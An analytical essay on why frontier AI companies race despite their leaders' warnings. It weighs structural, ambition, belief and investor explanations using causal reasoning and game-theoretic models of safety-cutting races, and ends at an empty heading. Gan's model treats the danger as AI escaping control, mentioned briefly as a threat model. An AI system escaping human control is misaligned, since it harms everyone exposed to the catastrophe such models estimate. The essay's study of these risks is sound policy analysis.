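# Why AI companies race: structural traps, founders' ambition, ideology and investor pressure

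## What there is to explain, and four explanations of it

Frontier AI companies are the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known outside China. Each keeps building stronger models while watching what the others release, which people commonly call a race. In the sense that matters for safety, companies are racing if each develops faster, or more riskily, than it would under a rule binding all of them; competing for customers is not enough by itself.

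Oddly, several of the people running this race say it is too fast. The clearest case is Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models gain capabilities. He wants pacing, which means slowing capability development, but not stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right". Yet Anthropic, as Outlook India pointed out, had already submitted a draft filing for a stock-market listing, and xAI had raised $20 billion to accelerate its infrastructure and AI development.

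By the end of November the warnings were stronger. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, Amodei now suggested that companies should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and that the government should be able to block training runs. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wanted shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's training by six weeks. But eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws, and the models were still becoming more capable.

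Only part of the industry shows this contradiction. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta prefers market-led safeguards, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, sees no need for new regulation, according to *Διχασμένοι οι κολοσσοί της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης για την ανάπτυξή της*, a Cypriot news report from Politis. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes some leaders as bristling at the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. If leaders see no emergency, racing doesn't contradict what they say, though the race may still need explaining.

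The simplest answer to the puzzle is that the worried leaders don't mean what they say. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giants can afford and start-ups can't. The blogger Scott Alexander replies, in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, that these leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to protect; Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, eight years before he co-founded Anthropic. That is good evidence that they didn't invent the danger to sell shares, though the particular rules they now propose could still benefit their companies. If the warnings are sincere, it is harder to explain why these leaders are building the technology they warn about.

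Control over these companies takes several forms. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit subsidiary. Anthropic went public in November 2026 with founder control, meaning voting rights that let founders outvote other shareholders. Its seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, while a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the board. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, traced the design partly to those two men's arrangements.

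### Four questions in one

"Why do they race?" sounds like a single question, but it runs together at least four.

One question is why anyone started building advanced AI at all. Musk had warned about it for years and then founded a company to make it. Another question is why development is so fast. Amodei says progress has become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. If he is right, part of the pace comes from better tools and would be there whatever anyone's motives were. The motives would still have to explain how hard the companies push on those tools.

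Another thing to explain is why safety work gives way. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, pairs his remark with Microsoft's own description of its chatbot release as "frantic". This question is separate from speed, because a company could in principle move fast and hire enough safety researchers to match, or move slowly and still neglect them.

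The last thing to explain is why nobody stops. According to an Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their strongest internal models are no longer safe to release, and some want to stop training new ones. Leaving a race may be much harder than declining to enter it. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing this one could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

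An explanation can work well for one of these questions and badly for another. Competition explains why the fourth company to enter has to move quickly, but it doesn't explain much about the first, which had no rivals to keep up with. Debts to suppliers may explain why a company can't stop now, but not why it was founded, since it had no such debts then. A belief that AI will cure most diseases gives a company reason to enter and to hurry, but no obvious reason to skimp on safety, because the cures depend on the AI working as intended.

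### The four accounts

According to the structural account, companies race because of the situation they are in, whoever leads them. If one company slows down alone, its rivals take its customers and researchers, and the dangerous model arrives about as soon as it would have anyway. So each company does best by racing, although all would prefer that none did. This is known as a structural trap or multipolar trap (game theory makes the conditions exact). Companies can be caught in it just by wanting to stay in business, even if nobody is greedy or reckless. Economists and policy analysts often see the race this way. Ethics Unwrapped cites Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who worried about companies trying to outpace each other without outside safeguards, and Gladstone AI, a firm that the US government commissioned to study the risks and that blamed "an acute competitive dynamic". Lab leaders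 see it this way too, and Amodei wants a legal speed limit that binds every competitor at once. Because the structural account excuses the people who run the labs, it deserves more scrutiny when it comes from them.

On the ambition account, AI companies race because particular founders want to be the one who builds or controls advanced AI. Besides profits, winning would bring such a founder fame, power and influence over how things turn out, which together can be called the private benefit. Journalists who write about the founders often give this explanation. Andrew Marantz of the New Yorker remarked that people don't get into the history books by prudently not building something. The strongest form of the account doesn't require hypocrisy, since a founder may believe all his own warnings and conclude that, with so much at stake, he should be the one in charge. The same belief then leads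 him both to warn and to race. Where the founders hold the votes, shareholders can't force them to race or to slow down.

On the belief account, companies race because their leaders are convinced that speed is good, necessary or inevitable. Critics of Silicon Valley's ideologies give this explanation, and so, in a way, do the believers, who cite these convictions as their reasons. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Anyone who thinks like this will measure delay in lives lost. Amodei also writes that not building the technology may leave it to authoritarian powers, which makes holding back look dangerous as well as wasteful. A person with these convictions would hurry even without close rivals or pressure from investors, so belief is an explanation in its own right.

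The capital account explains the race by pressure from shareholders, lenders and sellers of computing power, whose expectations and terms push the companies on. Financial journalists tend towards this explanation, as do some former executives. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, says that the companies are simply trying to maximise their revenue. The sums involved are large enough for the explanation to be taken seriously. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that Anthropic's filing for its listing showed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) noted that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with equipment, offers to finance the payments, and has now bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares.

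Anthropic's case counts against any version of the capital account in which investors apply pressure through shareholder votes. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes a structure that insulates the company from investor pressure, and according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic has warned shareholders that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission. This counts for much less against a version in which the pressure comes from bills, because the company has to pay them even if its investors can't give it orders.

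### What makes two explanations rivals

Quotations won't settle which account is right, because the same remark can support several. Musk has said that, as long as somebody is going to build artificial general intelligence, he might as well try to be first. That fits ambition ("be first") and a belief in inevitability ("somebody is going to") equally well, and a structural theorist could also cite it as evidence.

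A better approach is to say that X explains racing if changing X, with everything else held fixed, would change the racing. Philosophers call this the interventionist account of causation, and James Woodward worked out one of its best-known versions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates it with a barometer. The needle drops before a storm because low air pressure causes both the drop and the storm, so pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring a storm. Similarly, the most ambitious founders might run the fastest companies only because fast-moving industries attract ambitious people, in which case making the founders less ambitious would not slow the race.

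Woodward's conditions for a proper intervention are strict, and real events often break them. The intervention alone must set the value of X. It must not affect the outcome by a route that bypasses X, or come from something that does. Other causes of the outcome must stay as they were. For example, a board might dismiss an ambitious founder, and the company might then slow down. If the board acted because money was running out, or if the dismissal frightened off lenders, the lack of money may have slowed the company, and the founder's ambition may have had nothing to do with it.

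This idea matters for the structural account, whose main cause is the absence of a common rule. On the interventionist view, an absence can be a cause. A gardener's failure to water a plant is a cause of its death, because watering would have saved it. Likewise, if a binding limit would slow the companies, the lack of one is a cause of their speed.

The size of an effect also depends on the background. In symbols, the effect of changing X from x′ to x in circumstances B is Y[do(x), B] − Y[do(x′), B], where Y is the outcome and "do" means that an intervention sets the value. Take some invented numbers for how many major models a company releases in a year:

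| | Rivals race | Rivals hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious founder | 6 | 4 |
| Cautious founder | 5 | 1 |

Replacing the founder removes one release a year if rivals are racing and three if they are holding back, so how much the founder matters depends on what rivals do. Changing the founder alone removes one release and restraining the rivals alone removes two, but doing both removes five. If the real world is anything like this, someone who tests each factor separately will find both effects disappointingly small and may wrongly give up on changing both together.

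Two accounts are rivals when they answer the same question and imply different results from the same change. Ambition could have started the race and competition could keep it going; these claims are compatible because they answer different questions. But it can't be true both that the pace would fall if a particular founder left and that it would stay the same.

International relations scholars have had a version of this argument for decades. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz sorted explanations of war into three levels: the individual, the internal organisation of the state, and the system of states with no authority above them. He favoured the third. Byman and Pollack (2001), in *Let Us Now Praise Great Men*, describe one of his reasons, which is that human nature is constant and so can't explain why Europe was at war in 1914 but at peace in 1910. They reply that people differ a great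 deal, and that these differences can explain what a constant can't. The same reasoning applies fairly well to AI. Human greed doesn't explain why companies race now and didn't twenty years ago, but the goals of a particular founder might.

The structural explanation applies to the system, and the ambition explanation to the individual. Ideology and investor pressure can each apply at more than one level. Ideology may be one person's conviction, or it may be part of a company's culture and outlast that person. Investors' terms become part of how a company is organised, but if all investors demand the same growth from every company they fund, those terms look more like part of the system.

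Byman and Pollack also give an example of how to check the individual level. In January 1762 Prussia was close to collapse under attack from France, Austria and Russia. Then the Russian empress Elizabeth died unexpectedly, and her successor Peter, who idolised the Prussian king, made peace at once and called the armies home. Russia's ruler had changed, but its position had not. This comparison is the replacement test, which checks whether another person in the same role would act the same way. Greenstein (1967), in *The Impact of Personality on Politics*, recommended it as a rough mental exercise in which one imagines how the other available actors would have performed in comparable circumstances.

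The word "available" is important there. If one Anthropic co-founder replaced another as chief executive and nothing changed, the situation might have left them no choice, or the two might want and believe the same things, having started the company together. We learn that the person mattered if a replacement behaves differently, but we learn much less if the replacement behaves the same, unless he or she comes from a different pool. Byman and Pollack expect individuals to matter more when power is concentrated and in times of great change, and both conditions seem to hold at the AI labs. But their evidence comes from rulers, who had no competitor ready to hire away their staff.

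The remaining complication is that the cause that started the race may not be the one that sustains it now. *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), an essay on historical explanation, describes how a first step that could easily have gone another way becomes harder to reverse as money, knowledge and careers come to depend on it. Reversal remains possible but is difficult and uncommon. Anthropic's leases would fit this pattern. Its founders may have begun out of conviction in 2021, but if they changed their minds entirely tomorrow, the company would still have $417 billion of commitments. So even if ambition or belief started the race, removing it today might not slow the race.

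More than one of these explanations can be true. The same person can want glory, believe AI will cure diseases, be under financial pressure and fear a competitor. It is more useful to ask which of these factors would change the pace if it changed now, and the answer may differ between companies.

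## How competition can trap companies that would rather go slower

The structural account depends on the idea of a multipolar trap, which many people who worry about AI know from Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Suppose several competitors share a value, and one of them discovers that it can get ahead by sacrificing that value. According to Alexander, the others must then sacrifice it too or lose their place to someone less scrupulous. If they all do, they have lost the value and nobody is further ahead than before.

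One of the essay's fourteen examples, as the blogger Zvi summarises it in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, is about fishermen who would all gain if everyone used filters, but who can't punish those who profit by going without. The trap exists only if going without a filter is profitable, the fishermen who use one suffer for it, and nobody can enforce a rule. A drug company, for instance, can't beat its rivals by skipping clinical trials, because regulators won't let it sell the drug.

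The metaphor doesn't show how strong the competitive pressure is. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander's essay seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and suggests that niceness would win if they were only 95% selfish. We need a quantitative model to tell whether such a small change could free AI companies.

### A race between teams that skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the founding model of the AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a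 disaster with probability 1 − s.

The number µ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is large, a weak team gains little by dropping its precautions, because the strong teams are too far ahead. If µ is close to zero, any team can overtake any other by being reckless.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

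In one case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This assumption fits 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but had little idea how hard AI would be to build. If all n teams choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/µ.
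- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous by ε. The cost is ε/n.

Teams keep cutting safety until the better chance of winning no longer outweighs the added risk of disaster. This happens at s = µ/(en), or at total safety (s = 1) if that number is above 1. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team gains by changing its choice alone. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With µ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), that is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Extra teams raise the risk because each one is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

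Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Putting two teams and µ = 1 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 0% |

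The paper's most surprising result is that the race is safest when no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind, and its safety level equals its lead divided by e. AI companies publish their benchmark scores and probably know a good deal about each other, so this last case may be the closest to their situation. If so, a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader.

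More competitors don't always make a race more dangerous, though. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability strongly affects who wins, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to win against many rivals.

In two of the three rows, the risk of disaster falls to zero as enmity does, so without enmity there is mostly no race. In the middle row, a one-in-three chance of disaster remains even among teams that bear each other almost no ill will, because weaker teams take more risks in this equilibrium. If the strongest team became more careful, a weaker and more reckless team would win, so the strongest team stays careless. But when enmity is exactly zero, complete safety by every team is also an equilibrium, because no team can do better than certain success. The remaining risk therefore comes from teams expecting each other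 to be careless.

Enmity is a motive, and Armstrong and colleagues take it as given without asking what produces it. Some of it comes from the market, because a rival's success takes away customers whatever anyone feels. But a founder who wants to be the one who builds the AI, or who is convinced that a rival would misuse it, also has a high e. The formula treats all of these the same way. So the founding model already allows for ambition or ideology, and anyone who cites it to show that motives don't matter is misreading it.

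### A game between two labs

The size of the loss from a disaster also matters, as a simpler game with invented numbers illustrates. Two equally able labs each choose Fast or Careful. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning a prize worth 100. If they choose differently, the Fast lab has an 80% chance. The risk of disaster is zero if neither lab is Fast, 15% if one is and 20% if both are. Each lab's payoff is its expected winnings minus its expected loss from a disaster. If each lab would lose 100 in a disaster, a lab that goes Fast against a Careful rival gets 80 − 15 = 65, and the rival gets 20 − 15 = 5.

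| What a lab gets | Loss of 100 | Loss of 300 | Loss of 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Careful | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Fast against Careful | 65 | 35 | −25 |
| Careful against Fast | 5 | −25 | −85 |
| Both Fast | 30 | −10 | −90 |

When the loss is 100, each lab does better by choosing Fast, whatever its rival does. It gets 65 instead of 50 if the rival is Careful, and 30 instead of 5 if the rival is Fast. Yet both labs would rather be Careful together and get 50 each than be Fast together and get 30 each, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be Careful isn't very reliable here, because each lab gains by breaking it.

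At a loss of 300, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each lab does best by matching its rival, choosing Careful if the rival is Careful (50 rather than 35) and Fast if the rival is Fast (−10 rather than −25). The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one in which both labs hold back and one in which both race. At a loss of 700, Careful is always the better choice, so neither lab races.

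The switches come at losses of 200 and 600. Going Fast always adds 30 to a lab's expected winnings. Against a Careful rival, it also adds 15 percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile only if the loss is under 200. Against a Fast rival, it adds only 5 points, because the rival has already created most of the danger, so it is worthwhile up to a loss of 600. Between 200 and 600, a lab will race only if its rival does. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a different game with the same three zones.

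Each lab's decision depends on how much it thinks it would itself lose in a disaster. Harm to everyone else is a hazard externality, the danger a company ignores because it falls on others. If the labs counted no loss at all, each would get 50 whether they raced or not, and neither would want a common rule, however much danger the public was in.

We can use this to check Nintil's suggestion. Suppose each lab is 5% unselfish, meaning it gives its rival's payoff 5% of the weight it gives its own. If the lab's loss from a disaster is 100, this doesn't change its choice, because the weight would have to be over a third even to stop it from exploiting a Careful rival. But suppose the rest of the world would also lose 20,000, and the lab gives that loss a weight of 5%. This adds 1,000 to the loss it considers, which makes Careful its best choice in every case. So a little concern for the public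 is enough here, as long as the lab believes the danger is real.

### The objection that AI isn't an arms race

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI at AI Impacts, has argued for years that people call AI an arms race without checking the payoffs. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she starts with a real arms race, in which weapons cost one unit each and whoever has more of them takes ten units from the other side. Building is always better than not building, but both sides would be better off out of the game. She then changes the payoffs so that if anybody builds, everybody loses everything. A rival's building is no longer a reason to build, because there is nothing left to win.

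Grace's in-between version has a 50% chance of doom if anyone builds. A lone builder can expect to lose one unit, compared with nothing if both sides abstain. But if the other side is building, a side can expect to lose ten units by abstaining and only six by building too. Each side therefore does best by copying the other. With her payoffs, the game is an arms race when the chance of doom is below 45%, and a matching game like this one between 45% and 90%, while above 90% nobody should build. These figures are invented, as Grace says, and so are those in the two-lab game, but the pattern is the same.

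She also considers that one side's safety work can help the other, which the two-lab game leaves out. In one of her spreadsheet models, the rival puts everything into speed, and half the value of your safety work reaches them. Putting everything into safety reduces your chance of being first from 50% to zero, but it is still the best choice because making the rival safer is worth more than the chance of winning. This works only if the rival uses what you discover, and a company in a hurry may not.

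In a 2023 Time article, she described a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person thinks that Bob might sprint, and that he could sprint more carefully than Bob. She added that researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune may care a lot about which company wins, though it hardly matters to most people. In the two-lab game, this would make the prize bigger for the lab than for the public, and a bigger prize makes racing worthwhile at higher levels of danger.

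AI companies say they are racing and are moving fast, but Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that this does not show that racing is in their interest. She compares them to cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates, each determined to get one in before its enemies do, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The fact that other cities are doing this is not enough to make it a good idea. If she is right, the race comes partly from a mistake about the incentives, and beliefs would explain it as much as structural traps do.

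The prisoner's dilemma remains a popular starting point. Root's (2026) RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with one between the United States and China. Some critics deny that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, because breaking a truce is not always worthwhile. Suppose winning is worth W, a disaster does harm D, and a lone builder has probability p of causing one. If the rival holds back, building alone is worth (1 − p)W − pD, and holding back is worth zero. Building is therefore the better choice only if p is below W/(W + D), which is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good.

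Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on who is leading the companies, because the payoffs depend partly on what each leader believes and wants. A leader who puts the chance of disaster at 20%, and thinks it would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, should want a truce and keep to it. One who agrees about how bad disaster would be but puts the chance at 1% should break it. Flatly denying that the race is a prisoner's dilemma therefore goes too far, and so does calling every race one, since both views assume that the industry alone determines the payoffs.

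Even where Grace is right about the payoffs, this doesn't dispose of the structural account. She shows that racing needn't be the best choice against a rival who holds back, but the companies don't have rivals who hold back. In a stag hunt, two labs that would both keep to a truce can still race indefinitely if neither expects the other to keep to it. At a loss of 300 in the two-lab game, a lab should be Careful only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be Careful too. At 250 it would need to be 70% sure, and at 400 only 25%. (She accepts that racing may be in your interest if the other side is racing, and recommends talking to them.)

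A lab can also be right to distrust its competitor. Suppose an unworried lab puts its loss at 100 and a worried one puts its own at 300. The unworried lab goes Fast whatever the other does. The worried lab knows this, so its best reply is to go Fast too, even though it would have kept to a truce. The real industry looks a bit like this, since Meta's and Nvidia's leaders see less of an emergency than Anthropic's. One unworried competitor is enough to keep a worried lab racing, even if that lab is telling the truth when it says it would slow down if the others did.

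### When two companies never stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Taken at face value, Hassabis's answer fits a stag hunt, while Amodei's worry about enforcement fits a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt with a lot of distrust. Neither remark proves much, since a leader who planned to break the agreement would say the same.

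In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin with these remarks and ask what makes coordination hard. Each lab in the two-lab game chooses once, but in this model firms keep choosing over time whether to continue. Two firms advance their technology at the same steady rate until each decides to stop, and a firm that has stopped can't start again. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Developing the technology also risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. Once both firms have stopped, they can keep earning profits without that risk.

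At every moment, a firm weighs how fast further development would raise its profits against the risk that a disaster will end them. Early on, the potential profits outweigh the risk, so the firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does. Once the risk is larger, it would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too. The same two firms can therefore start in something like a prisoner's dilemma and move into something like a stag hunt as their technology becomes more dangerous.

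If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race has a definite limit, which is the level of technology at which a firm wouldn't want to go further even if its rival stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this, have no reason to continue, and stop too. Competition still does harm by raising the limit. With the numbers from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms stop at about 1.0 on the model's scale if revenue doesn't depend on who is ahead. If revenue depends moderately on who is ahead, the limit is about 3.5.

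Slow news makes things worse, because a firm that stops loses ground until its rival finds out, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the news is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster, though there are still equilibria in which they stop. In the worked example, however, the average delay would have to exceed fifteen periods, while disaster would arrive after one period on average. Slow news alone therefore doesn't look like a strong reason to race perpetually, at least when the danger is that high.

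Distrust does much more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be a "crazy type" that will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if trust is low enough, *every* equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are sane. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may either stop together immediately or never stop. At high levels, stopping first is worth the risk, and a perpetual race between two sane firms becomes less likely as trust grows.

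If news takes two periods on average, their formulas and example figures imply that firms need to see at least about a 9% chance that the rival is sane to escape the race. So little trust is enough because the danger in the example is enormous. If the rate of disaster is 0.6 per period instead of 1, the threshold rises to about 38%. Firms that face a smaller danger need more trust to escape because they lose more by stopping alone instead of racing on.

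Better monitoring can even undermine an agreement to stop. When a firm can quickly learn whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting to find out, and if both firms wait, neither stops. At intermediate levels of trust, speeding up monitoring can first break an agreement to stop together, and make it safe for one firm to stop first only once monitoring is much faster.

The firms in this model want only profits and can still race to their ruin, which strongly supports the structural explanation. But low trust means suspicion about a rival's character, so ambition can keep a race going even at a company whose leaders have none. Cautious leaders may race because they think a rival founder would never stop, whether for glory or out of conviction, and they may be wrong about him.

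The model fits the industry least well in assuming that firms can't restart once they stop. Anthropic's six-week delay was temporary by design, and OpenAI could resume training after its pauses. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the model's ceiling no longer holds if firms can resume. The threat of resuming could keep firms racing past it, or could support an agreement to stop well before it. They also consider a danger that persists after everyone has stopped. Only the growth of such a danger restrains the firms. A severe but constant danger doesn't slow them, because they face it whether they stop or not.

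### When one side is ahead

The two-lab game and *Racing to Ruin* both start with equal competitors. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues at KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and elsewhere, allows one side to be ahead. It is about states competing for superintelligence, so applying it to companies is a stretch, but the effect of a lead should carry over. In the model, each side either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth less, and both sides lose C in a catastrophe.

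Which of four possible "worlds" the rivals are in depends on the size of the lead and on C, which is how bad a catastrophe would be relative to how good winning would be. In one, Preemption, both sides race. In another, Trust, they both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other, as in a stag hunt. In a third, Safe Harmony, both pause. If the sides are equal and the winner takes everything, the paper's formulas for well-informed rivals give Preemption when C is below about 1.6, Safe Harmony when it is above about 8.9, and Trust in between. So a joint pause would be stable even at a C of 2, if the two sides could rely on each other.

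The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when one side is ahead. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. For example, if the leader would win 88% of the time when both sides make the same choice, this happens for values of C between roughly 1.4 and 3.6. Among AI companies, it would mean that the leading firm could be cautious and still expect to win, but the firms behind it couldn't. Unlike in a stag hunt, reassurance wouldn't help here, because the laggard would race even if it were certain that the leader had paused.

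Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium may start to serve states' interests sooner than most people assume, because the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising. This is the weakest part of the paper, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The evidence is opinion polls, open letters, summits and new safety institutes, none of which shows how much a government would give up to avoid a catastrophe. Two of the seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and so has an interest in this conclusion.

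Two competing American AI companies differ from two competing states because they have a government above them that could bind both at once. No authority can order both the United States and China to stop, so they would have to trust each other or verify what the other does. The lack of a common rule for the companies is therefore partly the government's decision.

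## How much of the speed competition explains

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate how much AI companies would slow down if a government bound them all to one speed limit. The games described so far don't answer this because they use numbers chosen to illustrate a point. In Gan's model, three racing labs get through a critical stage of AI development in 18 months, and a common rule would stretch that to 69 months.

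The critical stage, a "takeoff period", starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab does. Safety research always gets 5% of it. The lab sets a fixed share for capability research for the whole period and leaves the rest for customers. At full speed, capability research gets 50%. Cutting this to 25% delays the finish by only about four months, because a slower lab has more computing power by the time it reaches each later stage.

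Running a model of a given capability carries some danger, and training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet carries more. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the standard rate cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. A slower lab therefore faces the danger for more months but knows more about safety at each stage, and with the paper's main numbers the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure. A catastrophe at any of the three labs ruins them all, but each lab counts only its own loss (the hazard externality).

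The labs also compete for a commercial prize that only one of them can win. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ, the contest sensitivity, measures how much the market rewards arriving early. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three were level.

A lab keeps slowing down until another month of delay is no longer worth it. The benefit of a month is the amount it takes off the cumulative hazard, which is the running total of the danger (a total of 0.01, or 1%, is roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe). Suppose there are N labs, money loses value at a rate r per month, and the prize makes up a share π of what the whole industry is worth. A racing lab will then accept another month only if it removes at least this much hazard:

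Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The discount rate r appears because later profits are worth less, and N multiplies it because each lab counts only one Nth of the hazard it adds. The remaining term, the contest, is what a lab can gain by taking the prize from the others. With three labs, r at 0.25% and π at 50%, discounting contributes 0.25%, the hazard externality 0.5% and the contest 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%. Under a common rule, all the labs finish together and none can win the prize by being faster, so a month's delay is worth accepting if it removes just 0.25%.

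| | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months comes from putting a 3.1% share into the paper's formula for arrival dates.)

The top row is an input. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes the 50% research share. So the model takes this speed as given and calculates how much slower labs would go under other conditions.

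The bottom row is also an extreme case, because a research share of 0.06% is close to a halt. Its common rule maximises the labs' joint profits, leaving out what they earn from customers along the way. If the rule could delay the finish by at most a year, the best research share would be 7.7%, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

### Dividing up the difference

Racing adds 69 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. The share due to the contest depends on whether it is removed before or after the hazard externality. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which accounts for 91% of the increase. Removing the hazard externality first cuts the risk to 33%, leaving 39% of the increase to the contest. Gan reports both figures and their average, and repeats the calculation for a less dangerous world in which full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe.

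| Contest's share of the gap | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every private reason for speed, including the prize. Averaging the two orders is a convention, so 65% is not the true share of the race that competition causes. Both causes are part of the labs' situation, so the whole gap seems at first to support the structural account.

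In the same model, a lab that slows down alone also reduces the risk. If it cuts its research to the 0.06% set by the common rule, its rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop of 18 percentage points is only 27% of what the rule achieves when it binds everyone, but it is a lot for a single company. A leader who believed these numbers could hardly use the common excuse that slowing down alone achieves nothing. Part of the effect follows from the model's assumption that each lab creates a third of the danger.

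Publishing everything works much better. If every lab released its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so each would have to weigh the whole danger it was adding. The labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule, even without the rule. Gan calls this an ideal. In practice, releases come late, companies hold some research back, and foreign rivals read what they publish. The model also considers only the danger of AI escaping control and leaves out people who might misuse the findings.

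The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement that six companies signed in September 2026, does not slow the race in this model because it sets no limit on speed. Its audits could still make labs take more care. But if every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs would raise their research share to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. With the same safety share under a common rule, the risk would be 4%. The conclusion about speed is close to an assumption, though, because the labs in the model don't consider whether a rival will keep its word. The model therefore leaves out any trust that audits and regular meetings might build, and trust made a great deal of difference in *Racing to Ruin*.

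### What else could explain the missing 7.5%

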